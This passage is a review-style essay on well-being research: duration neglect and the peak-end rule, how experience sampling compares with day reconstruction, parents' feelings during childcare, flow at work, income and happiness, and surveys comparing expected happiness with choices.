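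Leaving duration out of a memory can also be sensible. Someone who remembers that a hotel was pleasant can decide separately whether to stay for three nights or ten. According to Ariely and Loewenstein, duration neglect causes bad decisions only when people don't know how long the next episode will last, can't control its length, and could have predicted it from the last one. They think this combination is rare. Four experts they consulted suggested, for example, that the length of a patient's colonoscopy is a poor predictor of how long the next one will take. Kahneman thinks the problem is more common, because people tend to judge an experience by how much they liked it unless something draws their attention to how long it lasted. The cold-water experiment supports him on this point, since many students knew that the long trial was longer and chose it anyway.

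The cold-water experiment also raises a problem for informed consent. Kahneman and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a doctor should be allowed to add a period of milder pain to a procedure just to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree if the doctor explained this beforehand, but patients who had tried both versions would probably prefer the longer one. Trying both produces the misleading memory, which weakens the usual case for trusting people who have tried both options over people who have only read a description. A patient could also have a good reason to accept the extra pain, such as wanting to be less afraid of the next cancer screening.

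Researchers can distinguish a mistake from a preference by showing people the record and asking again. If a student still wanted to repeat the long trial after learning that it was the short trial plus 30 seconds of pain, that would suggest a real preference. If he changed his mind, his first choice was probably a mistake. Kahneman and colleagues don't report asking this, but the student who muttered about his choice might well have changed it.

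### Another look at the father's evening

These experiments show that remembered utility can be a poor measure of how much pleasure or pain an experience contained. They don't show that momentary reactions are a good measure of what people value, because the researchers used those reactions as the standard and did not test them against anything else. That standard is reasonable for the pain of cold water.

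Summing momentary feelings is less clearly right for an experiment on waiting that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe. People who joined an unusually short simulated queue felt good for quite a while, even if it moved slowly, because they hoped to be finished soon. When they gave up hope, their feelings turned sharply negative, and their overall evaluations reflected only the disappointment. The sum would count every hopeful minute as a benefit. The hope was pleasant but mistaken, and people might reasonably decide that it did nothing to make the wait worthwhile.

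The father's ratings average about −0.2 for the evening, but they peak and end at +4, during the half hour when the child was asleep on his arm. The peak-end rule could therefore explain why he remembers the evening fondly, and it might also explain why he thinks the evening was worth having. An observer could test the second explanation by waiting for an evening that goes well until half past eight but ends with the child screaming. The father would probably remember that evening less fondly, but if he still said he was glad to have spent it with his child, his judgement would have to rest on something other than a happy ending.

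## Experience sampling and day reconstruction: what they record and how far they agree

The students who watched film clips could keep moving a slider for half a minute, but people can't do this for a whole evening at home, so researchers who study daily life have to take samples or rely on memory. In experience sampling, people report how they feel at several moments of the day. In day reconstruction, they divide yesterday into episodes and rate how they felt in each. The two methods give the same information only for some purposes, though researchers often assume they are equivalent.

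### The two procedures

*SEMA3*, a paper on survey software, describes a very early sampling study in which nine adults reported their feelings about once an hour for 30 days. Such studies were rare because people had to remember to make each report, but now their phones remind them. For *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments, Daily Diaries*, Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) used an app that beeped six times a day for a week, at random intervals of roughly one to three hours. Participants had eight minutes to start answering. They answered one question, "before the prompt, how happy were you feeling", on a slider that ran from "not at all" to "extreme".

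The same people also reconstructed one day of that week. They began by entering the time they had woken up. Then they thought of the day as a series of scenes in a film, typed a label and an ending time for each scene, and worked through to bedtime. Only after that did they say where they had been during each episode, who had been with them and how they had felt. They listed about 12 episodes on average. For the father's evening, one entry might look like this:

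- **Episode:** bath, then mopping the bathroom
- **Time:** 6:50 to 7:30 p.m.
- **Where and with whom:** at home, with my three-year-old
- **Feelings, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much):** happy 1, sad 0, frustrated 5

*As cold as a fish?*, a day reconstruction study of personality, explains that people list the whole day first so that they don't concentrate on its most memorable events. Because they know that nobody else will read this diary, they presumably find it easier to include the dull or embarrassing parts.

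Experience sampling relies very little on memory, but it burdens participants. Schneider and colleagues' participants answered 71% of the prompts, compared with 99% of the short surveys they filled in each evening. The missing answers aren't random. For example, the researchers told people not to respond while driving, so the data contain little about how it feels to drive. People who hate interruptions may be missing from the data entirely. In the first of two studies reported in *How was your day?* (2020), Neubauer, Scott and colleagues gave volunteers a two-day trial and kept only those who answered more than 80% of the prompts.

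Asking people how they feel can also change what they report. Neubauer and colleagues mention that frequent interruptions may make people respond carelessly, and that each prompt may help people remember a feeling they would otherwise have forgotten. If the father's phone beeps while he is mopping, some of the irritation he reports may be with the phone rather than the mopping.

Day reconstruction takes one sitting and doesn't interrupt people's activities. But it relies on day-old memories, it usually covers a single day, and people divide that day into episodes themselves. A father who enters "evening with my child, 6 to 9" has to mentally summarize three hours to give one rating, which the method is supposed to avoid.

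Researchers can also use phones to question people after a particular kind of event instead of at random times. Cobb and Gross compare this version with the other two methods in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*. It is attractive for inferring values because the observer knows what the person is reacting to.

### Rating the same moments twice

Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method*, ran two studies in which people rated the same moments using both methods. The methods agreed closely on how people felt on average in a given situation and how much time they spent in it. Agreement on differences between people varied from situation to situation, and agreement on how one person's feelings changed from moment to moment was quite low.

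It may seem odd that two methods can agree about the average and disagree about the moments that make it up. Suppose a woman rates her happiness on the bus to work on four mornings, and reconstructs each ride the following day. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated on the bus | 20 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Reconstructed next day | 38 | 41 | 42 | 39 | 40 |

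The averages are identical, but the two sets of ratings correlate at only 0.3. She seems to know what her bus rides are usually like but to have forgotten most of what distinguished each one.

Lucas and colleagues found preliminary evidence that reconstructed feelings may depend more on how pleasant people expected a situation to be than reports made at the time do. This is a serious problem for using reactions to check people's beliefs about what they enjoy. If a man believes that he loves gardening and rates yesterday's gardening accordingly, his rating will match his belief even if he spent the afternoon annoyed. The rating is then not independent evidence for the belief, just as the students' choice of the long cold-water trial was not independent of the memories they based it on.

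An earlier study by Dockray, Grant and colleagues (2010), *A Comparison of Affect Ratings...*, found closer agreement. In it, 94 working women rated their feelings six times a day and later reconstructed the same hours. After correction for random error, the correlations between the methods ranged from 0.58 for stress on a working day to 0.90 for happiness on a day off. But these correlations compare women with each other, so they show that the methods mostly agree about which women were happier. This is compatible with Lucas and colleagues' finding that the methods disagree about when a person was happier.

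Schneider and colleagues compared experience sampling, day reconstruction and a rating of the whole day that participants made each evening, in a sample of 90 Americans aged over 50. Each figure below is a correlation across people.

| | Sampling and evening ratings | Sampling and day reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Average happiness | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Average sadness | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| How much happiness varied | 0.68 | 0.54 |
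| Size of changes in happiness from one report to the next | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| How far happiness carried over to the next report | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Experience sampling and day reconstruction agree less about how a person's happiness changes than about how happy the person is. The difference in coverage, seven days for sampling and one for reconstruction, does not seem to explain this, because the correlations hardly changed when the researchers used only the sampled reports from the reconstructed day. A better explanation is that some of these quantities are hard to estimate from a few dozen reports by any method, so even two perfect methods would give different estimates.

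Sadness also varied less in people's reconstructions than in their sampled reports, as we would expect if they filled gaps in memory with what is usual. This evidence is weak, because the reconstruction used a coarser scale and asked about feeling "sad" instead of "dejected/blue/downhearted", which could also have reduced the variation.

### What people say in the evening

The US National Academies' *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) lists overall ratings of a day alongside experience sampling and day reconstruction. Overall ratings are much less work for participants. Neubauer and colleagues tested how well they match ratings made during the day. They studied 242 people in the Bronx for 14 days and 175 people in Syracuse, New York, for three separate weeks over about 18 months. Five times a day, participants rated how they felt right then, using words such as "happy", "joyful" and "frustrated".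 Before going to bed, they used the same words to rate how they had felt that day.

The evening ratings were good at identifying who was happier, with correlations above 0.9, but less good at identifying each person's better days. Within a person, the evening rating correlated between 0.59 and 0.66 with the average of that day's reports, so the two shared about 35–44% of their day-to-day variation. Some of the rest must come from moments the prompts missed. For example, a row with a colleague that spoiled the afternoon could easily fall between two of the five prompts.

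These are typical figures, and individuals differ a lot. Neubauer and colleagues cite an earlier study of 30 people in which the correlation ranged from −0.23 to 0.94. Each person's correlation came from at most 14 days, so chance accounts for some of the spread.

People also remembered their days as slightly worse than they had reported at the time. In the Bronx, evening ratings of negative feelings were about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale than the day's average. The gap was 4.3 points for people aged 25 to 40 and 1.6 points for those aged 53 to 65. Positive feelings showed no such gap, except that people over 65 in the Syracuse study remembered their days as a little better than they had reported.

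The peak-end rule got little support here. The day's most intense report and its last one improved predictions of how much negative feeling people remembered, but the effects for positive feelings were inconsistent. Where there were effects, they explained less than 3 percentage points more of the variation than the average alone. Ganzach and Yaor (2019) had predicted part of this pattern in *The Retrospective Evaluation of Positive and Negative Affect*. They argued that people remember negative information better, so peaks should matter more when people look back on bad feelings than on good ones.

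*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research using day reconstruction in three national samples, where the rule did no better. The best predictor of how people judged a day was the average of their feelings weighted by time, so a three-hour episode counted three times as much as a one-hour episode. How the day ended hardly mattered. But people also rated the episodes from memory, which should make those ratings agree better with their remembered judgment of the day. The result is still compatible with duration neglect, because an average ignores how long the whole experience lasted.

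### What people say after a month

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest of these tests in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* They combined four samples: 1,057 people from a German study, 278 from its Polish counterpart, and two groups of 222 and 332 recruited mainly among students at German universities. For four weeks, the 1,889 participants received four or five short surveys a day asking how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 6, that they felt happy. They returned 131,575 usable reports, not counting 2,192 that the researchers discarded because they gave the same answer to all six questions about feelings.

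Afterwards, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". In three of the samples, the researchers also randomly assigned people either to rate the statement "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" or to estimate their own average answer after being reminded of the surveys they had been filling in.

The average of a person's reports correlated 0.68 with the general statement, 0.58 with the statement about the past four weeks, and 0.74 with the estimated average. Scharbert and colleagues then tested whether a person's happiest and last reports predicted anything the average did not. Each weight below is the number of standard deviations a judgement rises when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

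| What people judged | Average report | Happiest report | Last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Happiness over the past 4 weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Their own average answer | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The weights of 0.04 and below are too small to distinguish from zero, so the peak and the end both mattered for the general statement, only the end mattered for the past four weeks, and neither mattered when people estimated their average answer. Even for the general statement, adding the peak and the end raised the variation explained only from 45.7% to 48.1%. In the laboratory, the peak and end together predict memories about as well as the average does.

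People's best and last weeks had larger effects than their best and last moments. The best week even influenced people's estimates of their own average answers, with a weight of 0.21. People may reasonably treat a very good week as better evidence of a good month than a very good minute. But Scharbert and colleagues warn that the pattern may be a statistical artifact. Someone who answered every prompt in the student samples gave 140 reports, of which the best week contains 35 and the best moment only one, so the best week is much harder to separate from the average.

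The "peak" was also only the happiest of the moments when a phone prompt arrived. In the first two samples, all the prompts came between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The father gets home at six, so they would have missed his whole evening. The student samples also had a fixed prompt at 8 p.m., which would have recorded his −1 and missed the half hour at +4. If real peaks often fall between prompts, studies like this will underestimate their influence on memory.

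The wording of the question also affected how much people exaggerated. They remembered the four weeks as about a third of a standard deviation happier than they had reported at the time, but also as more anxious. They exaggerated their anxiety by 1.2 standard deviations when they judged the past four weeks and by 0.67 when they estimated their average answer. A researcher who can ask only one question should therefore word it to refer to specific occasions. The results for happiness may not carry over to other feelings, since peaks and ends had different effects on memories of anxiety, stress and energy. The participants were mostly young women in Germany, so people of other ages may remember differently, as they did in the Bronx.

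Whether this is an error depends on the question. Someone who says "in general, I feel happy" isn't trying to report a four-week average. Scharbert and colleagues suggest that people may learn things about themselves from a few extreme moments that they don't learn from ordinary ones, and that recent moments show where their lives are heading. A woman who was miserable for three weeks and then left a bad job could sensibly give the last week extra weight.

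Retrospective summaries may also predict what people will do better than momentary reports. Neubauer and colleagues cite a study of holidaymakers in which people's memories of a trip predicted their wish to repeat it better than their reports during the trip did. This makes memory the better guide to decision utility, but it doesn't show that people wanted to repeat the holidays they had enjoyed more.

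### Does a verdict on life just reflect today's mood?

The concern so far has been that summaries may distort what people felt. An older criticism is that people asked about their lives report how they feel at that moment instead of summarizing. If so, a question about life satisfaction would record another momentary reaction.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1983 paper by Norbert Schwarz, who later helped to develop day reconstruction, and Gerald Clore. They telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. As *Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic* recounts, the caller first asked some of them about the weather. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but not if the caller had mentioned the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their mood as information about their lives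 unless something reminds them that it has another cause.

However, mood doesn't affect every judgement in the same way. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes a later experiment in which people answered questions in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their lives higher but their own housing lower, presumably because they were comparing it with the room. Subtracting a fixed amount to correct for good mood would therefore make the housing ratings less accurate.

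Later research gives little support to the weather experiment's finding. Yap, Wortman and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, replicated this kind of research nine times with larger samples. Most of the replications found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction, and the effects that appeared were much smaller than the original ones. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, compared over a million Americans' life satisfaction ratings with that day's weather and found almost no connection. This second result is weaker evidence about mood, since sunshine may not cheer people up much.

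Richard Lucas, who worked on both of these papers and on the comparison of the two methods, defends global questions. He points out that people's answers stay fairly stable over years but shift after events such as losing a job. The earlier research that Kapteyn and colleagues cite supports him, because people's scores on a five-question scale correlated at about 0.8 when they took it twice. In the simplest model, anything that changed between the two occasions, including mood, accounts for at most a fifth of the differences between people.

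Even so, *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, a Croatian experience sampling study, found that people's judgements of satisfaction were closely related to how they felt at the time. The paper presents this as support for Schwarz's theory but acknowledges that something else could produce both. For example, people whose lives are going well have more to be cheerful about on any given day. Scharbert and colleagues' results also suggest a modest role for mood, since the last report had about a quarter of the weight of the four-week average in people's general judgements. But that report didn't necessarily show how people felt when they made the judgement, so its weight may understate the effect of mood.

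### People, situations and moments

How far an observer can trust these records depends on how fine a distinction they want to make. All the methods are good at telling people apart, and a short calculation shows why. In Schneider and colleagues' sampled reports, 63% of the variation in happiness came from lasting differences between people, and the rest from each person's ups and downs. If ρ is that share and the ups and downs are independent of each other, the reliability of an average of k reports is

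kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

One report has a reliability of 0.63, six together have 0.91, and thirty have 0.98. Real reports are less informative than this, because a bad mood at noon often lasts until two o'clock. A week of prompts is still plenty to find out who is generally happier, and an evening rating works nearly as well with less effort. But comparing people's general happiness is the least useful comparison for learning what someone values, because a cheerful person and a gloomy one may care about the same things.

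Comparing situations is more useful, and day reconstruction is better at capturing the uncommon ones. An activity that takes up 2% of a person's waking time would coincide with fewer than one of Schneider and colleagues' 42 prompts on average, but it would appear in a reconstruction of any day on which it happened. Since the two methods agree about average feelings in a situation, researchers can use day reconstruction, which is cheaper, to compare commuting with cooking across thousands of people. They should be more careful when asking whether an activity is as pleasant as people think, because people's beliefs about the activity may already have influenced their reconstructed ratings.

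Only a report made at the time is adequate evidence of how a person felt at a single moment. Even that report is hard to check, because asking about the same moment again yields an answer affected by the first. An observer would have to ask the father after each event to learn whether the flooded floor or the fourth reading of the book annoyed him. If the observer waits until the next day, the father may rate both by how annoying he thinks such things usually are.

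## How people feel during the activities they say matter

Most parents would say that looking after their children matters more to them than watching television. But when researchers ask people how they felt during each part of the previous day, people tend to report feeling better while watching television than while looking after their children.

The best-known figures come from *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (2004), in which Kahneman and four colleagues asked 909 employed women in Texas to reconstruct a workday. The women rated 12 feelings in each episode from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). In the table, "positive" is the average of feeling happy, feeling warm or friendly, and enjoying oneself. "Negative" is the average of six feelings, such as frustration and worry.

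| Activity | Positive | Negative | Tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate relations | 5.10 | 0.36 | 3.09 |
| Socializing | 4.59 | 0.57 | 2.33 |
| Watching television | 4.19 | 0.58 | 3.54 |
| Looking after children | 3.86 | 0.91 | 3.56 |
| Housework | 3.73 | 0.77 | 3.40 |
| Working | 3.62 | 0.97 | 2.42 |
| Commuting | 3.45 | 0.89 | 2.75 |

Looking after children came 12th out of 16 activities for positive feelings, just behind napping. Only work involved more negative feelings, and only napping involved more tiredness.

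Yet in earlier surveys that asked people how much they enjoyed activities in general, time with their children came first and their jobs came fourth, after trips and seeing friends. Kahneman's team thinks that "I enjoy my kids" expresses a general belief, which can coexist with "but they were a pain last night". Someone answering the general question may think of a perfect afternoon at the zoo instead of a typical day, or may be embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they don't much enjoy their children.

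If this explanation is right, parents are mistaken about how the time feels, and perhaps about how good it is for them. But they may value something about the time that doesn't show up in their feelings, or the survey may be too crude to support the comparison.

The survey is rather crude. Television was only a third of a point more pleasant than childcare on a seven-point scale, and childcare was almost exactly as pleasant as the women's average waking hour (3.86 against 3.89). The averages for television and childcare also come from different groups, since 75% of the women watched television that day and only 36% looked after children. If mothers of young children sleep badly, they may enjoy everything less, including television. Sleep made a big difference in this survey. At home, the gap in enjoyment between the best and worst sleepers was more than half as large as the gap between relaxing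 with friends and commuting.

The results also depend on how people categorize their activities. The women's positive feelings averaged 4.04, above the average for the day, across all the episodes in which they interacted with children, whatever else they were doing. People probably tend to label the chores as "taking care of my children". The father, for example, might record mopping the bathroom as childcare and the half hour with the child asleep on his arm as relaxing.

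### Other studies of parents

The Texas women rated the previous day from memory, so their beliefs about childcare may have influenced their ratings. Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, avoided most of this problem by signalling 100 employees in Germany seven times a day for a week to report how they felt. They counted looking after children as a social duty, and people felt more tense during social duties than during any of the other 17 kinds of activity. This supports the Texas result only weakly because the category had 72 reports and also included doing work for other people.

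In the Pew Research Center report *Parents' Time with Kids More Rewarding Than Paid Work*, Wang (2013) found that American parents considered time with their children more rewarding than their jobs, but also more exhausting. The Texas women were also more tired with their children than at work, perhaps partly because people look after children in the evening.

Other researchers compared parents with childless people. Some found that parents felt worse, and others found little or no difference. These comparisons can't show how parents feel about time with their children. A father who worries about money may be gloomier than his childless neighbor and still enjoy reading a bedtime story to his child more than anything else in his day.

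### Pleasant or worthwhile

White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities*, suspected that the Texas survey had left out part of what makes an hour good. They asked 625 members of a German online panel to reconstruct the previous day and rate their thoughts about each episode as well as their feelings. The pleasure score was the average rating for happy and relaxed, minus the average for anxious, sad, frustrated and impatient for the episode to end. The reward score averaged six other ratings: how focused, engaged and competent people felt, and how strongly they agreed that the activity was worthwhile and meaningful, was useful to others, and helped them achieve important goals.

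Several activities ranked very differently on the two scores:

| | More rewarding than average | Less rewarding than average |
|---|---|---|
| **More pleasant than average** | praying, exercising, socializing | watching television, eating |
| **Less pleasant than average** | working, housework | commuting, self-care |

Time with children ranked in the middle of the activities for pleasure, but only work was clearly more rewarding. White and Dolan suggest that "I enjoy my kids" may be true if "enjoy" covers reward as well as pleasure.

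What someone was doing accounted for 23% of the variation in reward but only 7% of the variation in pleasure. So we can infer little about what someone is doing from a report that they feel good, let alone whether they think it is worthwhile.

Half of the questions behind the reward score are about competence, usefulness to others and important goals, so a paid job is almost certain to score well. A nurse who hated her job could still truthfully say that it was useful to others. White and Dolan also acknowledge that people may call an unpleasant activity rewarding to justify the time they spend on it, which could account for some of the reward that parents report.

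Pleasure still mattered more than reward when people rated their overall satisfaction with an episode. Pleasure alone explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and adding reward explained another 7%. This is good evidence that people consider more than pleasure when they judge an episode, but it doesn't suggest that pleasure is a minor consideration.

Comparing activities can also give a different answer from comparing episodes. The more pleasant of the 18 activities were slightly less rewarding (a correlation of −0.22, which could easily be chance with so few activities), but the more pleasant of about 3,000 episodes were slightly *more* rewarding (0.16). Cheerful people who rate everything highly could account for some of the correlation across episodes. But a parent who finds childcare less pleasant than television may also feel best on the evenings with the child that seem most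 worthwhile. In that case, feelings would be a better guide to which evenings the parent values than to whether the parent values childcare more than television.

The choice of feelings also affects the ranking. Sex came first in the Texas study, but Jarrett (2009), in *Maybe having kids is a good idea after all*, points out that it ranked only in the middle for pleasure in White and Dolan's study, far below watching television. Their pleasure score was higher for relaxing activities, which favoured television, while the Texas score included warmth towards other people. White and Dolan also had too few reports of sex to include it in their main statistical tests.

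### Absorbed at work, wishing to be elsewhere

Work presents a similar puzzle. In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) signalled 78 workers at random times for a week to study flow, the state of being so absorbed in a demanding activity that one loses track of time. The great majority of flow experiences happened at work. Yet people were more motivated during leisure, and at work they more often wished they were doing something else. Later studies have also generally found more flow at work, according to *A Scoping Review of Flow Research*.

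Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre thought people were judging their desires "by social conventions rather than by the reality of their feelings". On this view, people at work say they want to be elsewhere because work is conventionally seen as what you have to do and leisure as what you want to do. They also suggested that many people are bad at organizing their free time and end up watching television. If they were right, people are mistaken about what is good for them, and a record of their reactions could correct the mistake.

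Engeser and Baumann are reluctant to accept the first explanation because, if people answer one question on the form according to convention, it isn't clear why researchers should believe their other answers. They also criticize the measurements. The 1989 study assumed that people were absorbed whenever they rated both the challenge and their own skill above their personal average, without asking them directly. And someone in an interesting meeting may wish to be doing something else, such as going on a date, without disliking the meeting.

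Engeser and Baumann measured flow directly with ten questions and separated active leisure, such as sport or seeing friends, from passive leisure, such as resting or watching television. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

| | Flow | Tension | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 3.01 | 4.92 |
| Active leisure | 5.20 | 2.45 | 5.45 |
| Passive leisure | 4.33 | 2.34 | 5.24 |
| Creative hobbies (part of active leisure) | 5.72 | 2.25 | 5.68 |

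People were slightly more absorbed at work than in active leisure, but they were happier and less tense in both active and passive leisure. During creative hobbies, such as painting, gardening and making music, they were more absorbed, happier and less tense than at work, so an accountant who would rather be painting isn't ignoring her feelings. Preferring leisure to work is paradoxical only if absorption is the only feeling that counts.

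Engeser and Baumann also considered whether flow at work makes people happier that evening. They found no sign of this, but their signals were about two hours apart, which may be too long to detect such an effect.

Another result from this study is a bigger problem for inferring values from feelings. Participants rated how far something important was at stake, how much a mistake would matter, and how worried they were about failing. On average, the higher these ratings were, the more absorbed and the less happy people were. Two of the three questions come close to measuring anxiety, which explains some of the link with unhappiness. But appraisal theory predicts a link even without this overlap. A surgeon worries about an operation only if she cares how it turns out, and she may well be happier doing something she cares about less, such as washing her car.

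It isn't entirely certain that people feel worse at work. *Just how miserable is work?*, a meta-analysis of feelings at work and outside it, describes the earlier evidence as mixed. But the broad pattern extends beyond Texas and Germany. In *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*, Ayuso-Mateos, Miret and colleagues (2013) surveyed 47,222 adults in China, Ghana, India, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and Spain, using a shortened form of day reconstruction. When they grouped activities by the feelings people reported, leisure activities tended to form one group, and work and housework another.

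### Does money stop mattering?

People work hard to earn more money, so income is another place to look for a gap between what people pursue and how they feel. It is also a good test of method, because two large studies of income and feelings found opposite results, and the researchers later worked out why.

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a daily American survey. Respondents answered yes or no to whether they had experienced certain feelings "during a lot of the day yesterday". Happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year, while people's overall evaluations of their lives kept rising beyond that. Many readers concluded that money beyond $75,000 serves only as a measure of success.

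Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021) used 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults. At random moments, they received the question "How do you feel right now?" on their phones and answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same gain, whether from $30,000 to $60,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000. The slope was nearly the same below and above $80,000 (0.109 and 0.110).

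Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they ranked people within each income band from least to most happy and compared those at the same rank across bands. Among people 15% of the way up the ranking, happiness rose with income until about $100,000 and then leveled off, with the slope falling from 1.90 to 0.34. At 30%, the slope hardly changed (1.33 below $100,000 and 1.21 above). Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The plateau therefore existed, but only among roughly the least happy fifth. The researchers suggest that the misery remaining at that income comes from things like bereavement, heartbreak and depression, which money does little to relieve.

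The 2010 study missed the gains among happier people because its yes-or-no questions could not measure them. At high incomes, the average score for positive feelings was already 89% of the maximum, so it could not rise much further. Suppose three people would rate their happiness at 40, 70 and 90 out of 100, and that anyone above 50 answers yes. With higher incomes, their ratings might be 40, 75 and 98. The average rises from about 67 to 71, but two of the three still answer yes. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the questions to a dementia test that can measure how severe someone's dementia is but not how clever a healthy person is, because nearly every healthy person passes.

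The studies also asked about different times, one about yesterday and the other about the present moment, and Killingsworth's participants were not a representative sample, so comparing the studies doesn't isolate the effect of question format. But the phone data flattened at about the income, and for about the share of people, that the format explanation predicts.

*Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (Capra and Kniesner, 2025) reinterprets these results for economic policy. It argues that extra income raises happiness as much for the rich as for the poor, which would undermine the case for giving poor people's gains more weight in government cost-benefit analysis. This seems to confuse percentage gains with dollar gains. If happiness equals a + b × log(income), an extra dollar adds about b / income, so an extra $1,000 raises happiness roughly ten times as much for someone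 on $20,000 as for someone on $200,000.

All these effects are small. In the phone data, median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In the 2010 study, a fourfold difference in income made about as much difference to people's feelings as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. If the strength of a feeling showed how important its cause was, headaches would matter more than income, which might be true for someone who has a headache every day.

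### Mistakes, omissions and crude records

The income plateau clearly reflected crude measurement, since it largely disappeared when researchers used a finer scale. But a smaller gap remained between how income related to life satisfaction and how it related to momentary feelings. In Killingsworth's data, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.09. The Texas survey had a similar gap (0.20 and 0.05). Married women in that survey were also slightly more satisfied with their lives than divorced women, although the divorced women's days were slightly more pleasant.

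Kahneman's team argues that asking people how satisfied they are with their lives makes them exaggerate how much their circumstances matter. A rich woman thinks of her wealth when asked to judge her life, but for most of the day she is thinking about her inbox or her lunch. However, a person can have good reason to care about something she rarely thinks about. If her savings mean that her children could cope without her, she may value this highly and still go weeks without feeling anything about it. The correlations would look the same whether people exaggerate the importance of their circumstances or value things they rarely think about.

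For childcare, each explanation seems to account for part of the gap. Parents who call it the *most enjoyable* thing they do are probably wrong about how it usually feels. They may still be right to value it, because childcare rates much higher when researchers ask whether it was worthwhile. The label "childcare" is also too broad to show which parts they would gladly hand over to someone else.

Commuting's low scores on both pleasure and reward don't by themselves show that it is a mistake, though it looks like the best candidate for one, because hardly anyone commutes for its own sake. A man who drives an hour each way to live near the sea gets the benefit at home, in episodes that a survey would record as walking or eating dinner. To find out whether he had made a mistake, a researcher would have to compare his whole week with the week he would have had in a flat near the office.

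## Surveys comparing happiness with what people would choose

A researcher can describe two lives to a man who lives by the sea, his own and one in a flat near the office, and ask which would make him happier and which he would choose, even though he can't live both. If people always gave the same answer to both questions, a good enough measure of happiness would show what they wanted. Economists have now asked thousands of people such pairs of questions.

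### Sleep or salary

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 American adults reached by telephone, and 633 Cornell students. One of the 13 scenarios offered two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000 but had unusual work hours and allowed only about six hours of sleep. People said which job they thought would give them a happier life and which they thought they would choose.

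Across all the scenarios, the two answers matched 83% of the time on average. Most of the mismatches were in the same direction. In the Denver waiting room, 12% of people expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1% expected to be happier with the money but would take the sleep. If people had just been equally careless about both questions, the two kinds of mismatch should have been about equally common. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favored the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

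The students' mismatches varied a lot from one decision to another. (The percentages leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.)

| Expected to be happier with | But would choose | Share of students | Share with the opposite mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A career that follows their interests | A more practical career | 35% | 3% |
| More sleep | A higher salary | 23% | 1% |
| A more social college | A more selective college | 22% | 3% |
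| Sleep and schoolwork | Socializing | 17% | 6% |
| Going home for Thanksgiving | Saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple | An orange | 3% | 2% |

In the career scenario, 62% of students expected to be happier following their interests, but fewer than half of those students (27 out of 62) would do it. Of the students who would follow their interests, 90% expected to be happier that way, compared with 50% of those who would take the practical career. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which makes expected happiness weak evidence of what students would choose in one of the larger decisions of their lives.

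Some of the gap may come from the survey itself, since people who are asked two similar questions in a row may think the answers should differ. When Benjamin and colleagues asked each person only one of the questions, the average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected to be happier with it fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

The 83% also depends on the trade-offs the researchers happened to set. Some of the Denver patients chose between a well-paid career and one that would leave a legacy, at three different salaries. About 12% gave mismatched answers at any one salary, but 22% did so for at least one of the three. This suggests that some people would choose the option they expect to be happier with at one salary but not at another.

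### What else people wanted

The students also predicted how each option would affect 11 other parts of their lives, such as their health and social life. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, and the other 11 together explained 21%. All 12 explained 41%, so on average the other 11 explained little beyond what expected happiness already did. Of those 11, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status contributed most. A one-point rise in expected happiness went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point scale of choice, compared with 0.12 for purpose and 0.06 for status.

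The averages include the choice between an apple and an orange, where the other 11 parts of life added only 2 percentage points to the variation explained. In the career scenario they added 13, raising it from 24% to 37%. Benjamin and colleagues based that scenario and three others on students' lists of their most important decisions, and expected happiness was generally a poorer guide to choice in those four. Testing a happiness measure on snacks would therefore exaggerate how well it works.

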